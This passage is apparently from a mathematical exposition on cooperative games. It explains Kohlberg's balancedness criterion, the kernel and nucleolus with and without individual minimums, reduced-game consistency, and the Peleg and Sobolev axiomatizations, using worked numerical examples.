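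At (4, 14, 24) the collection changes at four thresholds, and at each one its coalitions can be given positive weights that add up to 1 for every player.

| Threshold | New coalitions | Weights for the whole collection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} | ½ each |
| −4 | {1} | {1, 2} and {1, 3}: ¼ each; {2, 3}: ¾; {1}: ½ |
| −14 | {2} | {1, 3} and {2, 3}: ½ each; {1, 2}, {1} and {2}: ¼ each |
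| −24 | {3} | ⅓ each |

The equal split already fails at the threshold 12, where the collection contains only {2, 3}, so no weights can give player 1 a total of 1.

*Simplifying the Kohlberg Criterion on the Nucleolus* (2016) presents the test as a procedure that adds coalitions level by level, starting with those with the largest excess, and stops when the collection is no longer balanced or contains every coalition. The test takes finitely many steps because there are finitely many coalitions, though their number is very large when there are many players.

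#### The form with side payments

The balance condition rules out transfers between players that would improve the division. A *side payment* is a list of transfers y that add up to 0, and a coalition's gain or loss is the total for its members. Orshan and Sudhölter use an equivalent form of Kohlberg's criterion: x is the pre-nucleolus exactly when, at every threshold, any side payment that takes nothing from any coalition in the collection also gives nothing to any of them.

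If x fails the test, some side payment helps at least one coalition in the collection and hurts none. If the payment is small enough, every coalition outside the collection still has a smaller excess than every coalition inside it. No excess in the collection rises and at least one falls, so the list improves and x is not the pre-nucleolus.

Now suppose that x passes the test, and let z be the pre-nucleolus. The largest excess at z is no larger than at x, so the coalitions with the largest excess at x lose nothing from the side payment z − x. Because x passes the test, they gain nothing either, and their excesses are the same at both divisions. The coalitions at the next level then can't have a larger excess at z, or the list at z would come after the list at x. So they lose nothing from the side payment, and by the test they gain nothing. Continuing down the levels, we eventually reach every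 single-player coalition, so nobody's payoff changes and x is z.

One half of the link between side payments and balanced collections is a line of arithmetic. If the collection has balancing weights λ_S, then

∑ λ_S y(S) = y(N) = 0,

because each player's transfer counts with a total weight of 1. If no y(S) is negative, they must all be 0, since the weights are positive.

The other half uses linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a linear expression subject to linear constraints. For a given collection, consider the problem of maximising the total gain ∑ y(S) over side payments that take nothing from any coalition in it. If x passes the side-payment test, the answer is 0. Every linear program has a companion, its *dual*, and when the original problem has a finite optimum, the dual must have a solution. In Grabisch's proof, the solution consists of a number μ_S ≥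 0 for each coalition in the collection and a number m such that, for every player i,

∑ (1 + μ_S) = m, summed over the coalitions S in the collection that contain i.

Each term is at least 1, so m is positive and the numbers (1 + μ_S)/m are balancing weights. Therefore, by duality, either some side payment improves the division, or there are balancing weights that prove no such payment exists.

This form also shortens the check at (4, 14, 24). If a side payment leaves the total of every pair unchanged, it must be 0 for every player, because each player's payoff is the fixed total of all three minus the total of the other two. So once the pairs pass the test at the threshold 2, the test also holds at every lower threshold.

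#### Balanced collections

*Enumerating Minimal Balanced Collections* (Bludov and Zuev, 2025) describes balanced collections geometrically. Each coalition is a corner of a cube with one dimension per player, with coordinate 1 for each member and 0 for everyone else. A collection is balanced when some weighted average of its corners, with every weight positive, lies on the cube's main diagonal at a point other than the origin. In a three-player game, the three pairs are the corners (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Their average, (⅔, ⅔, ⅔), is on the diagonal, so the pairs form a balanced collection. The collection containing only {2, 3} is not balanced, because its single corner, (0, 1, 1), is off the diagonal.

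A balanced collection is *minimal* if no smaller collection inside it is balanced. Any way of splitting the players into separate groups is an example, and so are the three pairs. A minimal balanced collection of n players has at most n members and only one set of weights. Every balanced collection is a union of minimal ones, but a large game has far too many minimal collections to list. Complete lists exist for up to seven players, and Bludov and Zuev proved that for large n the number is close to 2^(n² − n + 1) / n!. To check a particular division, it is much more practical to test the collections that arise from it by solving linear programs than to look them up in a list.

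#### Where an unequal split of the market fails

In the two-by-two market with a = 0.2, each seller gets 0.2 and each buyer gets 0.8. At the threshold 0, the collection consists of the four seller-buyer pairs, and giving each pair a weight of ½ balances it. At the threshold −0.2, each seller alone joins the collection, and so do both sellers with either buyer. Every coalition then has at least as many sellers as buyers, and some have more. In a balanced collection, the weights of the coalitions containing any given player add up to 1, so the total for the two sellers must equal the total for the two buyers. With positive weights, the sellers' total here is always larger, so the collection is not balanced.

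The division improves if each buyer gives the same small amount to a different seller. Every seller-buyer pair then gets the same total as before, while the coalitions with more sellers than buyers all gain. The test fails in the same way for every a below ½, and for a above ½ it fails with the roles of sellers and buyers reversed. At a = ½ the collection passes the test at every threshold. At the threshold 0 it contains the four seller-buyer pairs, which weights of ½ balance. All the single players and all the groups of three join at −½, and weights of ⅙ balance the larger collection. The pair of sellers and the pair of buyers join at −1, and the weights become 1/7.

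The criterion also shows how the pre-kernel differs from the pre-nucleolus. Suppose we allow only side payments between two players, with j paying i. Such a payment takes nothing from any coalition in the collection if none of them contains j without i, and it gives something to at least one of them if some coalition in the collection contains i without j. A division passes this restricted test at every threshold when, for every two players i and j, the highest excess among coalitions with i but without j equals the highest excess among coalitions with j but without i. This condition is s_ij = s_ji, so the divisions that pass are exactly those in the pre-kernel. In the market, the pairs at the threshold 0 rule out every payment except one from both buyers to both sellers, or the reverse, and a test limited to two players at a time cannot detect such a payment.

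### Small changes in the worths

In practice, the worths are usually estimates, so it matters whether a small error in them could change the payoffs a lot. The pre-nucleolus is continuous, which means that if the worths change by a small enough amount, the payoffs change as little as we like. Kohlberg's criterion gives a short proof.

Take a sequence of games whose worths approach those of a game v. Their pre-nucleoli stay within a bounded region, for the same reason as in the existence proof, so a subsequence of them approaches a limit x. There are only finitely many ways to rank the coalitions by excess, so we can choose the subsequence so that the ranking is always the same. In the limit, coalitions with different excesses may become tied, but their order can't reverse. So every collection that a threshold produces at x is also produced by some threshold along the subsequence, and is therefore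 balanced. By the criterion, x is the pre-nucleolus of v. Since v has only one pre-nucleolus, the whole sequence must approach it.

The payoffs are linear in the worths while the ranking stays the same, but the slope can change when the ranking does. In the game with 42 to divide, suppose v(N) increases while the other worths stay fixed. Up to v(N) = 60, the three pairs are tied for the largest excess, and the players share each additional unit equally. At 60 the payoffs are (10, 20, 30), and player 1 alone has an excess of −10, the same as the pairs. From 60 to 80, {1} and {2, 3} have the largest excess, and player 1 gets half of each additional unit while the other two get a quarter each. The payoffs at 80 are (20, 25, 35). The payoffs are continuous at 60, but the rule for sharing an increase changes there. *On the regions of linearity for the nucleolus and their computation* is about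 finding the ranges of worths within which one linear rule applies.

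## Kernel and nucleolus: adding a guaranteed minimum for each player

The pre-nucleolus can give a player less than that player could get alone, as in the division (0, 1½, 2½). The nucleolus and the kernel avoid this because they are restricted to imputations, the divisions of v(N) that give every player i at least v({i}).

### The two definitions

The *nucleolus* is the imputation whose sorted list of excesses comes first in lexicographic order. It differs from the pre-nucleolus only in which payoff vectors are candidates. Maschler, Potters and Tijs (1992), in *The General Nucleolus and the Reduced Game Property*, point out that Schmeidler's original definition allowed any closed set of payoff vectors, so it covers both versions.

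Existence is easier to prove for the nucleolus than for the pre-nucleolus because the set of imputations is closed and bounded. The uniqueness proof still works, since the midpoint of two imputations is an imputation. But a game has imputations only if v(N) is at least the sum of what the players can earn alone. For example, if three players can each earn 1 alone but only 2 together, the game has a pre-nucleolus but no nucleolus.

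The *kernel* is the set of imputations x such that, for every two players i and j,

s_ij(x) ≤ s_ji(x) or x_j = v({j}).

The condition applies in both directions, so the two surpluses must be equal unless the player with the smaller surplus is at the minimum. That player would rather work alone than accept less, so the other cannot use the larger surplus to demand more. Maschler and Peleg say that i *outweighs* j when i has the larger surplus and j receives more than the minimum, so in the kernel no player outweighs another.

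The kernel contains the nucleolus whenever the nucleolus exists. If player i outweighed player j at the nucleolus, a small enough transfer from j to i would leave j at or above the guaranteed minimum and improve the list of excesses, as in the argument for the pre-kernel.

Iñarra and colleagues, like much of the literature, omit the prefix "pre-", so a theorem they report about "the nucleolus" may be false of the nucleolus as defined here. The safest way to tell which version an author means is to check the set of payoffs in the definition. If those payoffs must satisfy x_i ≥ v({i}), the author means the version with a guaranteed minimum. A definition of the kernel means that version if it makes an exception for x_j = v({j}).

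### When everyone together earns less

Suppose players 2 and 3 can earn 3 together, and every other coalition, including all three players, earns 0. An imputation must give each player at least 0 and add up to 0, so the only one is (0, 0, 0). It is therefore the nucleolus and the only point in the kernel. Player 2 has a surplus of 3 over player 1, while player 1 has a surplus of 0 over player 2. The exception applies because player 1 is at the minimum of 0.

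Without the minimum, player 1's payoff is negative. The excess of {1} is −x₁, and since the payoffs add up to 0, the excess of {2, 3} is 3 + x₁. The two excesses add up to 3, so the larger is at least 1.5, and it equals 1.5 only when x₁ = −1.5. Players 2 and 3 have identical roles and share the 1.5 equally, so the pre-nucleolus is (−1.5, 0.75, 0.75). The pre-kernel of a three-player game is always a single point, so this is also the only pre-kernel point, and the kernel and pre-kernel of this game have no point in common.

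Charging player 1 for joining a venture that earns nothing may seem odd, and players who are free to separate are unlikely to form such a venture. Players 2 and 3 will earn 3 together instead, and player 1 will be no worse off. The original definition of the kernel covers this case. Maschler and Peleg let the players split into groups, each of which divides its own worth, and they require balance only between members of the same group. With player 1 alone and players 2 and 3 together, the kernel gives (0, 1.5, 1.5). *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures* treats the nucleolus and several other solutions for players divided into groups.

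The charge matters only if something outside the game, such as a law or an old contract, keeps all three players together. Player 1 and the pair {2, 3} would earn 3 in total if they separated, so staying together reduces their total by 3, and the division determines who bears that loss.

| Guaranteed minimum | Division | Loss to player 1 | Loss to {2, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (−1.5, 0.75, 0.75) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
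| Each player gets at least 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| {2, 3} gets at least 3 | (−3, 1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 0 |

The last row uses a generalisation from the 1992 paper by Maschler and colleagues, in which any chosen coalition can refuse to cooperate unless it gets a stated amount. They observe that in the ordinary nucleolus, v({i}) both measures what player i could earn alone, as v(S) does for any coalition S, and sets a floor under i's payoff. The worth of a larger coalition sets no such floor. In this game the floor fully protects player 1 but doesn't protect the pair, though both would do better by leaving.

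The minimum is hard to justify by what player 1 could earn by leaving, because it changes the answer only when the three players have to stay together. In that case, what player 1 could earn alone is as hypothetical as what the pair could earn. A pair has to agree before leaving and a single player does not, but this matters only if players can leave, and then nothing keeps the three together and they are back in the case where they separate. There may be other reasons for a minimum, such as player 1 having no money to pay with, but they would not generally justify setting it at v({1}).

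Like the pre-nucleolus, the Shapley value gives player 1 a negative payoff in this game. It is (−1, 0.5, 0.5), because player 1 arrives last in a third of the possible orders and then lowers the total by 3.

### Why the difference disappears in zero-monotonic games

The pre-kernel guarantees each player a weaker minimum, the smallest amount that the player adds to any coalition. For player 1 in this game, that amount is −3. *The Positive Prekernel of a Cooperative Game* (Sudhölter and Peleg, 2000) proves this guarantee for a larger solution in which only positive surpluses have to balance, and the proof applies directly to the pre-kernel.

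Suppose that a division x gives player k less than k adds to every coalition it can join. When k joins a coalition, the coalition's worth rises by more than its members' total payoff, so its excess rises. Every coalition with the largest excess must therefore contain k. The largest excess is positive, because k's worth alone exceeds k's payoff, so none of these coalitions is N, which has excess 0. Let l be a player outside one of them. Player k's surplus over l is the largest excess in the game. Player l's surplus over k is smaller, because no coalition without k has the largest excess. The two surpluses differ, so x is not in the pre-kernel.

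In a zero-monotonic game, the smallest amount that player k adds to any coalition is v({k}). Every pre-kernel point is therefore an imputation, and since its surpluses balance exactly, it belongs to the kernel. The pre-nucleolus is in the pre-kernel, so it is also an imputation. Its list comes first among all pre-imputations, and hence among all imputations, so it is the nucleolus.

Iñarra and colleagues prove the result for the pre-nucleolus of superadditive games without using the pre-kernel. If every coalition with the largest excess contains the underpaid player k, the other players can lower that excess by each giving k the same small amount. Each of those coalitions gains because some of the contributors are outside it. By the same argument, no point in the least core of a zero-monotonic game pays anyone less than the minimum, so the nucleolus of such a game is always in the least core.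 The nucleolus is outside the least core in the game with a total of 0, where the largest excess is 3 at the nucleolus and 1.5 in the least core.

We still have to show that the kernel of a zero-monotonic game lies inside the pre-kernel, which means that the kernel's exception never applies. Suppose x is in the kernel and s_ij > s_ji for some players i and j.

Then j gets exactly v({j}) and can join any coalition without lowering its excess. Every coalition with the largest excess must contain i. If one did not, we could add j to it if necessary, and j's surplus over i, s_ji, would be at least s_ij. The largest excess is also positive, since j alone has an excess of 0, which makes s_ji at least 0 and therefore s_ij greater than 0.

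Among the coalitions with the largest excess, let S be one with the most members. S is not N, so some player k is outside it. If k got only v({k}), adding k to S would not lower the excess, and S would not have the most members. So k gets more than v({k}). Every coalition with the largest excess contains i, and S excludes k, so i's surplus over k is the largest excess in the game and k's surplus over i is smaller. Player i therefore outweighs k, which is impossible in the kernel because k gets more than v({k}).

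In the glove game, for example, the two owners of right gloves get their minimum of 0, but the claims balance without the exception because every maximum surplus is 0.

Zero-monotonicity is sufficient but not necessary for the nucleolus and the pre-nucleolus to coincide. Suppose three players earn 10 together, players 1 and 2 lose 1 as a pair, and every other coalition earns 0. Player 2 earns 0 alone but adds −1 by joining player 1, so the game is not zero-monotonic, yet the nucleolus and the pre-nucleolus are both the equal split. Most applications use zero-monotonic games, so the loose use of "nucleolus" rarely leads to a wrong number. It causes more trouble in general theorems, especially those that pass from one game to a smaller one.

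### How the minimum complicates the theory

Kohlberg's criterion is simpler for the pre-nucleolus, which has no guaranteed minimum for each player. According to the 1992 paper by Maschler and colleagues, Kohlberg proved the criterion for the nucleolus, and Sobolev later gave the pre-nucleolus version. For the nucleolus, we can add to the collection at each threshold the coalition {i} for any player i whose payoff is exactly v({i}). The coalitions already in the collection need positive weights, while the added ones can have any nonnegative weight.

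At (0, 0, 0) in the game with a total of 0, the collection at the threshold 3 contains only {2, 3}, so it is not balanced. Player 1 is at the minimum, so we can add {1} and balance the collection by giving both coalitions a weight of 1. Adding {1} means ignoring any side payment that takes money from player 1.

The minimum causes a deeper problem for *consistency*, a central axiom for these solutions. If some players accept their payoffs and leave, and the remaining players reconsider how to divide what is left, a consistent solution gives the remaining players the same payoffs as before. Their smaller game is usually the Davis–Maschler reduced game, in which they can still hire departed players for the payoffs those players accepted.

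Kleppe, Reijnierse and Sudhölter (2013), in *Axiomatizations of symmetrically weighted solutions*, use a three-player majority game to show that a reduced game may have no nucleolus. A single player earns 0, and any two or all three players earn 1. By symmetry the nucleolus gives each player ⅓. If player 3 accepts ⅓, players 1 and 2 have ⅔ to divide. Either of them could also form a coalition with player 3, which earns 1, give player 3 ⅓ and keep ⅔. In the reduced game each of them is therefore worth ⅔ alone, but the two together are also worth only ⅔. No division gives both players their minimum of ⅔, so the reduced game has no nucleolus. Its pre-nucleolus exists and still gives each player ⅓.

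Restricting attention to zero-monotonic games would not avoid the problem. The majority game is zero-monotonic, but its reduced game is not.

Snijders solved the problem in *Axiomatization of the Nucleolus* by changing the reduced game. When two or more players remain, Snijders caps the amount each player could earn alone in the reduced game at that player's proposed payoff x_i. The worths of larger coalitions stay the same. The proposed payoffs then always form an imputation. In the majority game, the amounts for players 1 and 2 fall from ⅔ to ⅓, and (⅓, ⅓) becomes the only imputation. Snijders proved that the nucleolus is the only solution that picks a single point, does not depend on the players' names, adjusts to changes in the unit and the zero point of the payoffs, and is consistent under the modified reduced game. Sobolev's theorem for the pre-nucleolus uses the standard reduced game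 instead.

The change weakens the test for pairs of players. At the equal split of 42, players 1 and 2 have unequal surpluses of 2 and 12. With player 3 paid 14, player 1 can earn 16 alone and player 2 can earn 26 in the standard reduced game. Its pre-nucleolus is (9, 19), so (14, 14) fails the test. Snijders's version lowers both amounts to 14, which makes (14, 14) the only imputation, so it passes. The modified test accepts the payoffs of any pair whose surpluses are both positive, however unequal they are, so the imbalance can only be detected by testing larger groups.

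*An axiomatization of the kernel for TU games through reduced game monotonicity* (Driessen and Hu, 2013) also modified the two-player reduced game so that it always has an imputation, and used the modified game to characterise the kernel. *An axiomatization of the nucleolus* (Potters, 1991) had earlier combined a restricted form of consistency with a continuity axiom.

In 1992, Maschler and colleagues removed coalitions from the game instead of players. They fixed the total payoff of each removed coalition and kept the original minimums. In the majority game, if we remove {3} and fix its payoff at ⅓, players 1 and 2 have ⅔ left to divide, and each still has a minimum of 0. The ⅔ that each could keep by hiring player 3 now counts only as a complaint, not as a minimum. This separates the two roles of v({i}) and makes consistency almost automatic. The nucleolus has the best list among all the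 permitted divisions, so it is still the best when we narrow them to a smaller set that includes it.

Maschler and colleagues' axioms cover both the nucleolus and the pre-nucleolus, with much simpler proofs than Sobolev's. But these axioms also require the solution to make the largest complaint as small as the permitted divisions allow. Sobolev's axioms do not involve complaints, and Maschler and colleagues themselves call Sobolev's result the deeper one.

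## The axioms that characterise each solution

The definitions of the pre-kernel and the pre-nucleolus both start from excesses, so anyone who doubts that v(S) − x(S) is the right measure of a coalition's complaint will not find them convincing. The axiomatic approach is to list properties that a rule for dividing v(N) should have in every game, then prove that only one rule has them all. This justifies the rule without referring to complaints. Sobolev gave such a proof for the pre-nucleolus in 1975, and Peleg gave one for the pre-kernel in 1986.

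A *solution* assigns to every game a possibly empty set of payoff vectors, each with entries that add up to at most v(N). The players of all games come from one pool of potential players, the *universe*.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Non-emptiness | Every game has at least one payoff vector in the solution. |
| Efficiency | Every payoff vector in the solution adds up to exactly v(N). |
| Single-valuedness | Every game has exactly one payoff vector in the solution. |
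| Covariance | If w(S) = αv(S) + β(S) for every coalition S, with α > 0 and a fixed amount β_i for each player i, then the solution of w consists of the vectors αx + β with x in the solution of v. |
| Equal treatment | Two players get the same if they are *substitutes*, meaning that they add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them. |
| Anonymity | Renaming the players renames the payoffs and changes nothing else. |

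Suppose the players dividing the 42 switch to a currency worth half as much, and player 1 also receives a grant of 10 in the new currency, which adds 10 to the worth of every coalition containing player 1. By covariance, the division (4, 14, 24) becomes (18, 28, 48). The factor α is the same for everyone, so the axiom covers a change in the unit of money but not a change in the scale of one person's utility.

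Equal treatment and anonymity are easy to confuse. In the two-by-two market, the sellers are substitutes, so equal treatment gives them the same payoff. A seller and a buyer are not substitutes, because only the buyer can trade with the other seller, so equal treatment does not require their payoffs to be equal. But exchanging both sellers with both buyers leaves the game unchanged, so a single-valued, anonymous solution must give all four the same payoff. When a solution contains several payoff vectors, anonymity only requires the set as a whole to stay the same under such an exchange. The core, for example, is anonymous but violates equal treatment. If two people can earn 100 together and nothing apart, they are substitutes, but the core contains both (100, 0) and (0, 100).

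### The game that remains when some players leave

The remaining axioms connect games with different numbers of players. Suppose everyone has agreed on x, and the players outside a group S accept their payoffs and stop negotiating. The Davis–Maschler *reduced game* describes what S has left to divide and what each smaller coalition T inside S could earn instead:

v_{S,x}(S) = v(N) − x(N \ S),

v_{S,x}(T) = max { v(T ∪ Q) − x(Q) : Q contains only players outside S }.

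In the three-player game, suppose player 1 leaves with 4 from the division (4, 14, 24). Players 2 and 3 have 38 left. Player 2 can cooperate with player 1, give them 4, and keep 16 of the 20 they would earn together, while player 3 can do the same and keep 26 of 30. The reduced game therefore has worths of 16 and 26 for the single players and 38 for the pair. The single worths add up to 42, which is 4 more than the 38 available, so if players 2 and 3 share the shortfall equally, they get 14 and 24, as before.

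Players 2 and 3 could earn 40 without player 1, yet the reduced game gives them only 38, because the group S as a whole must honour the original agreement. A smaller coalition may hire outsiders or act without them. Each player's single worth depends on hiring player 1, so players 2 and 3 could not both earn theirs at the same time.

A solution has the *reduced game property*, also called consistency, if for every x in the solution and every group S, the payoffs x gives the members of S belong to the solution of their reduced game. A solution has the *converse reduced game property* if a pre-imputation belongs to the solution whenever the payoffs it gives each pair of players belong to the solution of that pair's reduced game.

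The equal split of 42 fails even the test for players 1 and 2, who would get 9 and 19 in their reduced game instead of 14 each.

The pre-kernel has both properties because reduction leaves the maximum surpluses unchanged. If we subtract x(T) from the worth of T in the reduced game, we get

max { v(T ∪ Q) − x(T ∪ Q) : Q contains only players outside S }.

The excess of T in the reduced game is thus the largest excess that T can have in the full game with any choice of partners from outside S. To find the maximum surplus of i over j, we can choose the best partners outside S first and then the best partners inside it, which gives the same result as choosing them all at once. The surpluses of i and j are therefore equal in the reduced game exactly when they are equal in the full game.

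### Peleg's theorem for the pre-kernel

Peleg proved that the pre-kernel is the only solution that satisfies non-emptiness, efficiency, covariance, equal treatment, the reduced game property and its converse. He first determined the solution for two-player games and then extended the result to games with any number of players.

Let σ be any solution with the six properties. In a two-player game, covariance lets us subtract what each player could earn alone. Both players are then worth 0 alone, so they are substitutes. Non-emptiness guarantees that σ contains a payoff vector, and efficiency and equal treatment imply that it gives each player half of what remains. So in the original game, σ gives each player their own worth plus half the remainder, as the pre-kernel does. In a one-player game, non-emptiness and efficiency imply that σ contains only v(N).

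Now take a larger game and any x in σ. By the reduced game property, each pair of players' payoffs in x are in σ of that pair's reduced game. They are also in the pre-kernel of that reduced game, because σ and the pre-kernel agree on two-player games. The pre-kernel has the converse reduced game property, so x is in the pre-kernel of the full game. The same argument with σ and the pre-kernel exchanged shows that every pre-kernel point is in σ, so the two solutions are the same.

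The first half of the argument doesn't use the converse property, so any solution that satisfies the other five axioms lies inside the pre-kernel, and the pre-kernel is the largest such solution. The converse property then adds every point that passes the test on all pairs. In the market, it adds (1, 1, 0, 0), where the sellers keep everything, because each pair's payoffs belong to the solution of that pair's reduced game.

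The pre-nucleolus gives everyone ½ in the market, so it does not have the converse property. Driessen asked in 1991 whether it would have the property if the test used reduced games with one player removed, instead of two-player reduced games. The market is a counterexample. Under (1, 1, 0, 0), whichever player leaves, the payoffs of the other three are in the pre-kernel of their reduced game. The pre-kernel of a three-player game contains only the pre-nucleolus, so (1, 1, 0, 0) passes this stronger test too.

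Dropping any one of the six axioms lets in other solutions.

| Axiom dropped | A solution that satisfies the other five |
|---|---|
| Non-emptiness | The solution that is empty in every game |
| Efficiency | All payoff vectors with balanced surpluses that add up to v(N) or less |
| Covariance | An equal share of v(N) for each player |
| Equal treatment | All pre-imputations |
| Reduced game property | All pre-imputations at which any player who adds exactly c more than another to every coalition containing neither also gets exactly c more |
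| Converse reduced game property | The pre-nucleolus |

The equal split is consistent and treats everyone equally, but it ignores what the players could earn without each other. In this theorem, covariance makes these outside options count. It excludes the equal split because it requires a player's payoff to rise by 10 when the worth of every coalition containing that player rises by 10.

Orshan and Sudhölter drop the equal treatment requirement and study solutions that satisfy the other five axioms and give a single answer in every two-player game. Such a solution must still divide the shortfall equally when two players earn less together than apart. When they can earn more together, it can divide the gain in any proportion, even giving all of it to one player.

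A game with four players explains the difference. A coalition is worth −1 if it contains both players 1 and 2, and 0 otherwise, so players 3 and 4 add nothing to any coalition. Suppose each player's payoff must lie between the smallest and largest amounts that the player adds to a coalition. Players 3 and 4 then get 0, while players 1 and 2 share a loss of 1, so one of them gets −½ or less. Player 3 could form a coalition with that player, which is worth 0, give that player the same payoff as before, and keep at least ½. Player 4 could do the same. In their reduced game, players 3 and 4 therefore have the same positive worth alone but only 0 together. They each get 0, so they share the shortfall equally. By covariance, the shortfall must be shared equally in every two-player game that has one. The result also holds without the assumption about payoffs, though the proof is much longer.

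Zhang, van den Brink and Estévez-Fernández write in *The Prekernel of Cooperative Games with Alpha-Excess* that Peleg's axioms avoid any reference to comparisons of utility between people. This is true of their wording, but covariance and equal treatment still assume a common unit of money. These two axioms support equal division of money, which is equal division of utility only if a unit of money matters equally to everyone.

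### Sobolev's theorem for the pre-nucleolus

Sobolev proved that if the universe of players is infinite, the pre-nucleolus is the only solution that satisfies single-valuedness, covariance, anonymity and the reduced game property. Efficiency follows from these axioms. If a lone player has worth 0, doubling the worth leaves the game unchanged, so by covariance the payoff equals twice itself and must be 0. By covariance again, a lone player with any worth w gets w. In a larger game, the reduced game on player i alone has worth v(N) minus the others' payoffs. By the reduced game property, player i gets that amount in the original game too, so the payoffs add up to v(N).

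The pre-nucleolus clearly satisfies the first three axioms. Its consistency follows from the side-payment form of Kohlberg's criterion. Suppose a side payment among the members of S takes nothing from any coalition at or above some threshold in the reduced game. If every outsider gets 0, a coalition T ∪ Q of the full game, with T inside S and Q outside it, gains exactly what T gains. When T ∪ Q is at or above the threshold in the full game, either T is at or above it in the reduced game, or T is empty or all of S and gains 0. So no coalition at or above the threshold in the full game loses, and by Kohlberg's criterion none gains. Each coalition at or above the threshold in the reduced game is the part of such a coalition that lies inside S, so it also gains nothing. The payoffs of S therefore satisfy Kohlberg's criterion in the reduced game.

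Showing that no other solution satisfies the axioms is much harder. A single-valued, anonymous solution satisfies equal treatment, so by the first half of Peleg's proof it lies in the pre-kernel. This completes the proof for every game whose pre-kernel is a single point. For the other games, Sobolev embeds the game in a larger one with enough symmetry that only one payoff vector is possible.

For example, in a game with three players, {1}, {2, 3} and all three players together earn 0, and every other coalition loses 1. The pre-nucleolus gives each player 0. Adding player 4 as a partner for player 1 produces a larger game in which {1, 4}, {2, 3} and all four players together earn 0, and every other coalition loses 1. We can exchange the two pairs, or the members of either pair, without changing this larger game. A single-valued, anonymous solution must therefore give all four players the same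 payoff, which is 0 because they have 0 to divide.

If player 4 leaves with 0, player 1 can still earn 0 by hiring player 4, and players 2 and 3 can still earn 0 together. Every other coalition of one or two of the remaining players loses 1 with or without player 4. The reduced game is therefore the original three-player game, so each of its players gets 0 by the reduced game property.

For a general game, covariance lets us subtract the pre-nucleolus first, so that each coalition's worth equals its excess and the pre-nucleolus gives everyone 0. Naumova's *An Axiomatization of the Proportional Prenucleolus* describes how Sobolev adds the new players. By Kohlberg's criterion, the collection of coalitions at each threshold is balanced, and we can choose weights that are fractions with a common denominator m. If coalition S has weight m_S/m, we make m_S copies of it, so every player belongs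 to exactly m copies. Sobolev adds a new player for every other set of m copies, and adds duplicates where some original players belong to exactly the same copies, as players 2 and 3 do in the small game. We can then put any player in the place of any other by rearranging the copies.

The final game combines the thresholds by giving each player one such position at every threshold. Each copy becomes the coalition of all players whose position at that threshold includes that copy, and its worth is the threshold. The coalition of all players is worth 0, and every other coalition is worth the lowest excess in the original game. The axioms require this symmetric game to pay everyone 0. When the added players leave with 0, a coalition S of original players does best by joining the copy of S with the highest threshold, which equals the original worth of S. The original game is therefore a reduced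 game of the symmetric one, so its players also get 0.

The symmetric game can be very large. For the game with 42 to divide, the weights used earlier to check Kohlberg's criterion give 3, 35, 35 and 20 positions at the four thresholds, so the symmetric game has 3 × 35 × 35 × 20 = 73,500 players. A three-player game doesn't need this construction, because its pre-kernel is a single point, but a game with more players may need it.

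The construction depends on how the coalitions rank, and their complaints don't have to be differences. Naumova uses it to characterise a version of the pre-nucleolus based on the ratio between what each coalition gets and what it could earn, with covariance and the reduced game adapted to ratios.

### Why the universe has to be infinite

According to Kleppe and colleagues, Sobolev's theorem fails for every finite universe with at least four players. In the simplest case, with only four potential players, a four-player game is never the reduced game of a larger one, so consistency restricts its solution only through games with three or fewer players. Each of these smaller games has a single-point pre-kernel, so any pre-kernel point of the four-player game satisfies consistency.

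We can use this freedom to build another solution. We change the two-by-two market so that the sellers lose 1 if they work together without a buyer. The pre-kernel points are still (a, a, 1 − a, 1 − a) and the pre-nucleolus still gives everyone ½, but sellers and buyers are no longer interchangeable. The new solution assigns (1, 1, 0, 0) to this game, and the corresponding division to every game that we can get from it by renaming players or by a change that covariance allows. In all other games it equals the pre-nucleolus. This solution satisfies all four of Sobolev's axioms in a universe of four players, even though it gives the sellers everything in the changed market.

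If the set of potential players is infinite, the changed market is a reduced game of a larger symmetric game, and the axioms again require ½ for everyone. The argument for giving four people ½ each therefore depends on accepting the same rule in hypothetical games with many more players. Someone who wants a rule only for groups of four could accept every axiom and still choose (1, 1, 0, 0).

### Weaker symmetry, or none

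Kleppe and colleagues point out that Sobolev's proof needs anonymity only for renamings that leave a game unchanged. Orshan weakened the axiom further in *The Prenucleolus and the Reduced Game Property* (1993) by replacing anonymity with equal treatment. Sobolev's argument doesn't carry over directly, because two players can be interchangeable in a symmetric game without being substitutes, like a seller and a buyer in the original market.

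Some symmetry axiom is necessary, though. Orshan and Sudhölter give a solution that satisfies single-valuedness, covariance and the reduced game property but depends on the players' names. It uses the *positive core*, the set of pre-imputations at which every excess that is positive at the pre-nucleolus has the same value as there, and no other excess is positive. When the core is not empty, the positive core equals the core. The solution fixes an order of all potential players and gives the first player in the game the smallest payoff in the positive core, then the second player the smallest payoff still possible, and so on. In the three-city game, with the cities in numerical order, the result is (0, 90, 130), which gives city 1 nothing, unlike the pre-nucleolus.

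The equal split satisfies all of Sobolev's axioms except covariance. The Shapley value satisfies all except the reduced game property. The pre-kernel satisfies all except single-valuedness, as do some less familiar solutions that, unlike the pre-kernel, don't contain the pre-nucleolus.

### A consistent solution without the pre-nucleolus

The pre-kernel is the largest solution that satisfies non-emptiness, efficiency, covariance, equal treatment and the reduced game property. The pre-nucleolus is a single point inside it, but is not the smallest solution that satisfies these axioms, so we cannot replace single-valuedness by requiring the solution to be as small as possible. Orshan and Sudhölter showed this in 2003 with the cyclic four-player game, where neighbours earn 1 together and all four players earn 0.

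The pre-nucleolus of this game is the midpoint of the segment from (1, −1, 1, −1) to (−1, 1, −1, 1). Every point on this segment is in the pre-kernel, and the segment is also the positive core. Two neighbours' payoffs must add up to 0 to keep their excess at 1, and the segment ends where two opposite players together get −2, the amount they could earn on their own.

Orshan and Sudhölter's solution also puts the players in an order and gives the earlier ones as little as the positive core allows, but it includes the results of all orders, so it doesn't depend on the players' names. In this game, whoever comes first gets −1, the opposite player gets the same, and the other two get 1. The solution therefore consists of the two endpoints and leaves out the midpoint. As a set, it respects the game's symmetry, because any renaming of the players that leaves the game unchanged either keeps both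 endpoints or exchanges them.

In general, the solution first groups players together if no coalition with a positive excess at the pre-nucleolus separates them. It then orders these groups, minimises each group's total payoff in that order, and uses the sorted list of excesses to choose the individual payoffs. Orshan and Sudhölter prove that the solution satisfies non-emptiness, efficiency, covariance, equal treatment, anonymity and the reduced game property. Because it contains only finitely many points in each game, they can also show that it contains a smallest solution with the same properties, which can't be the pre-nucleolus.

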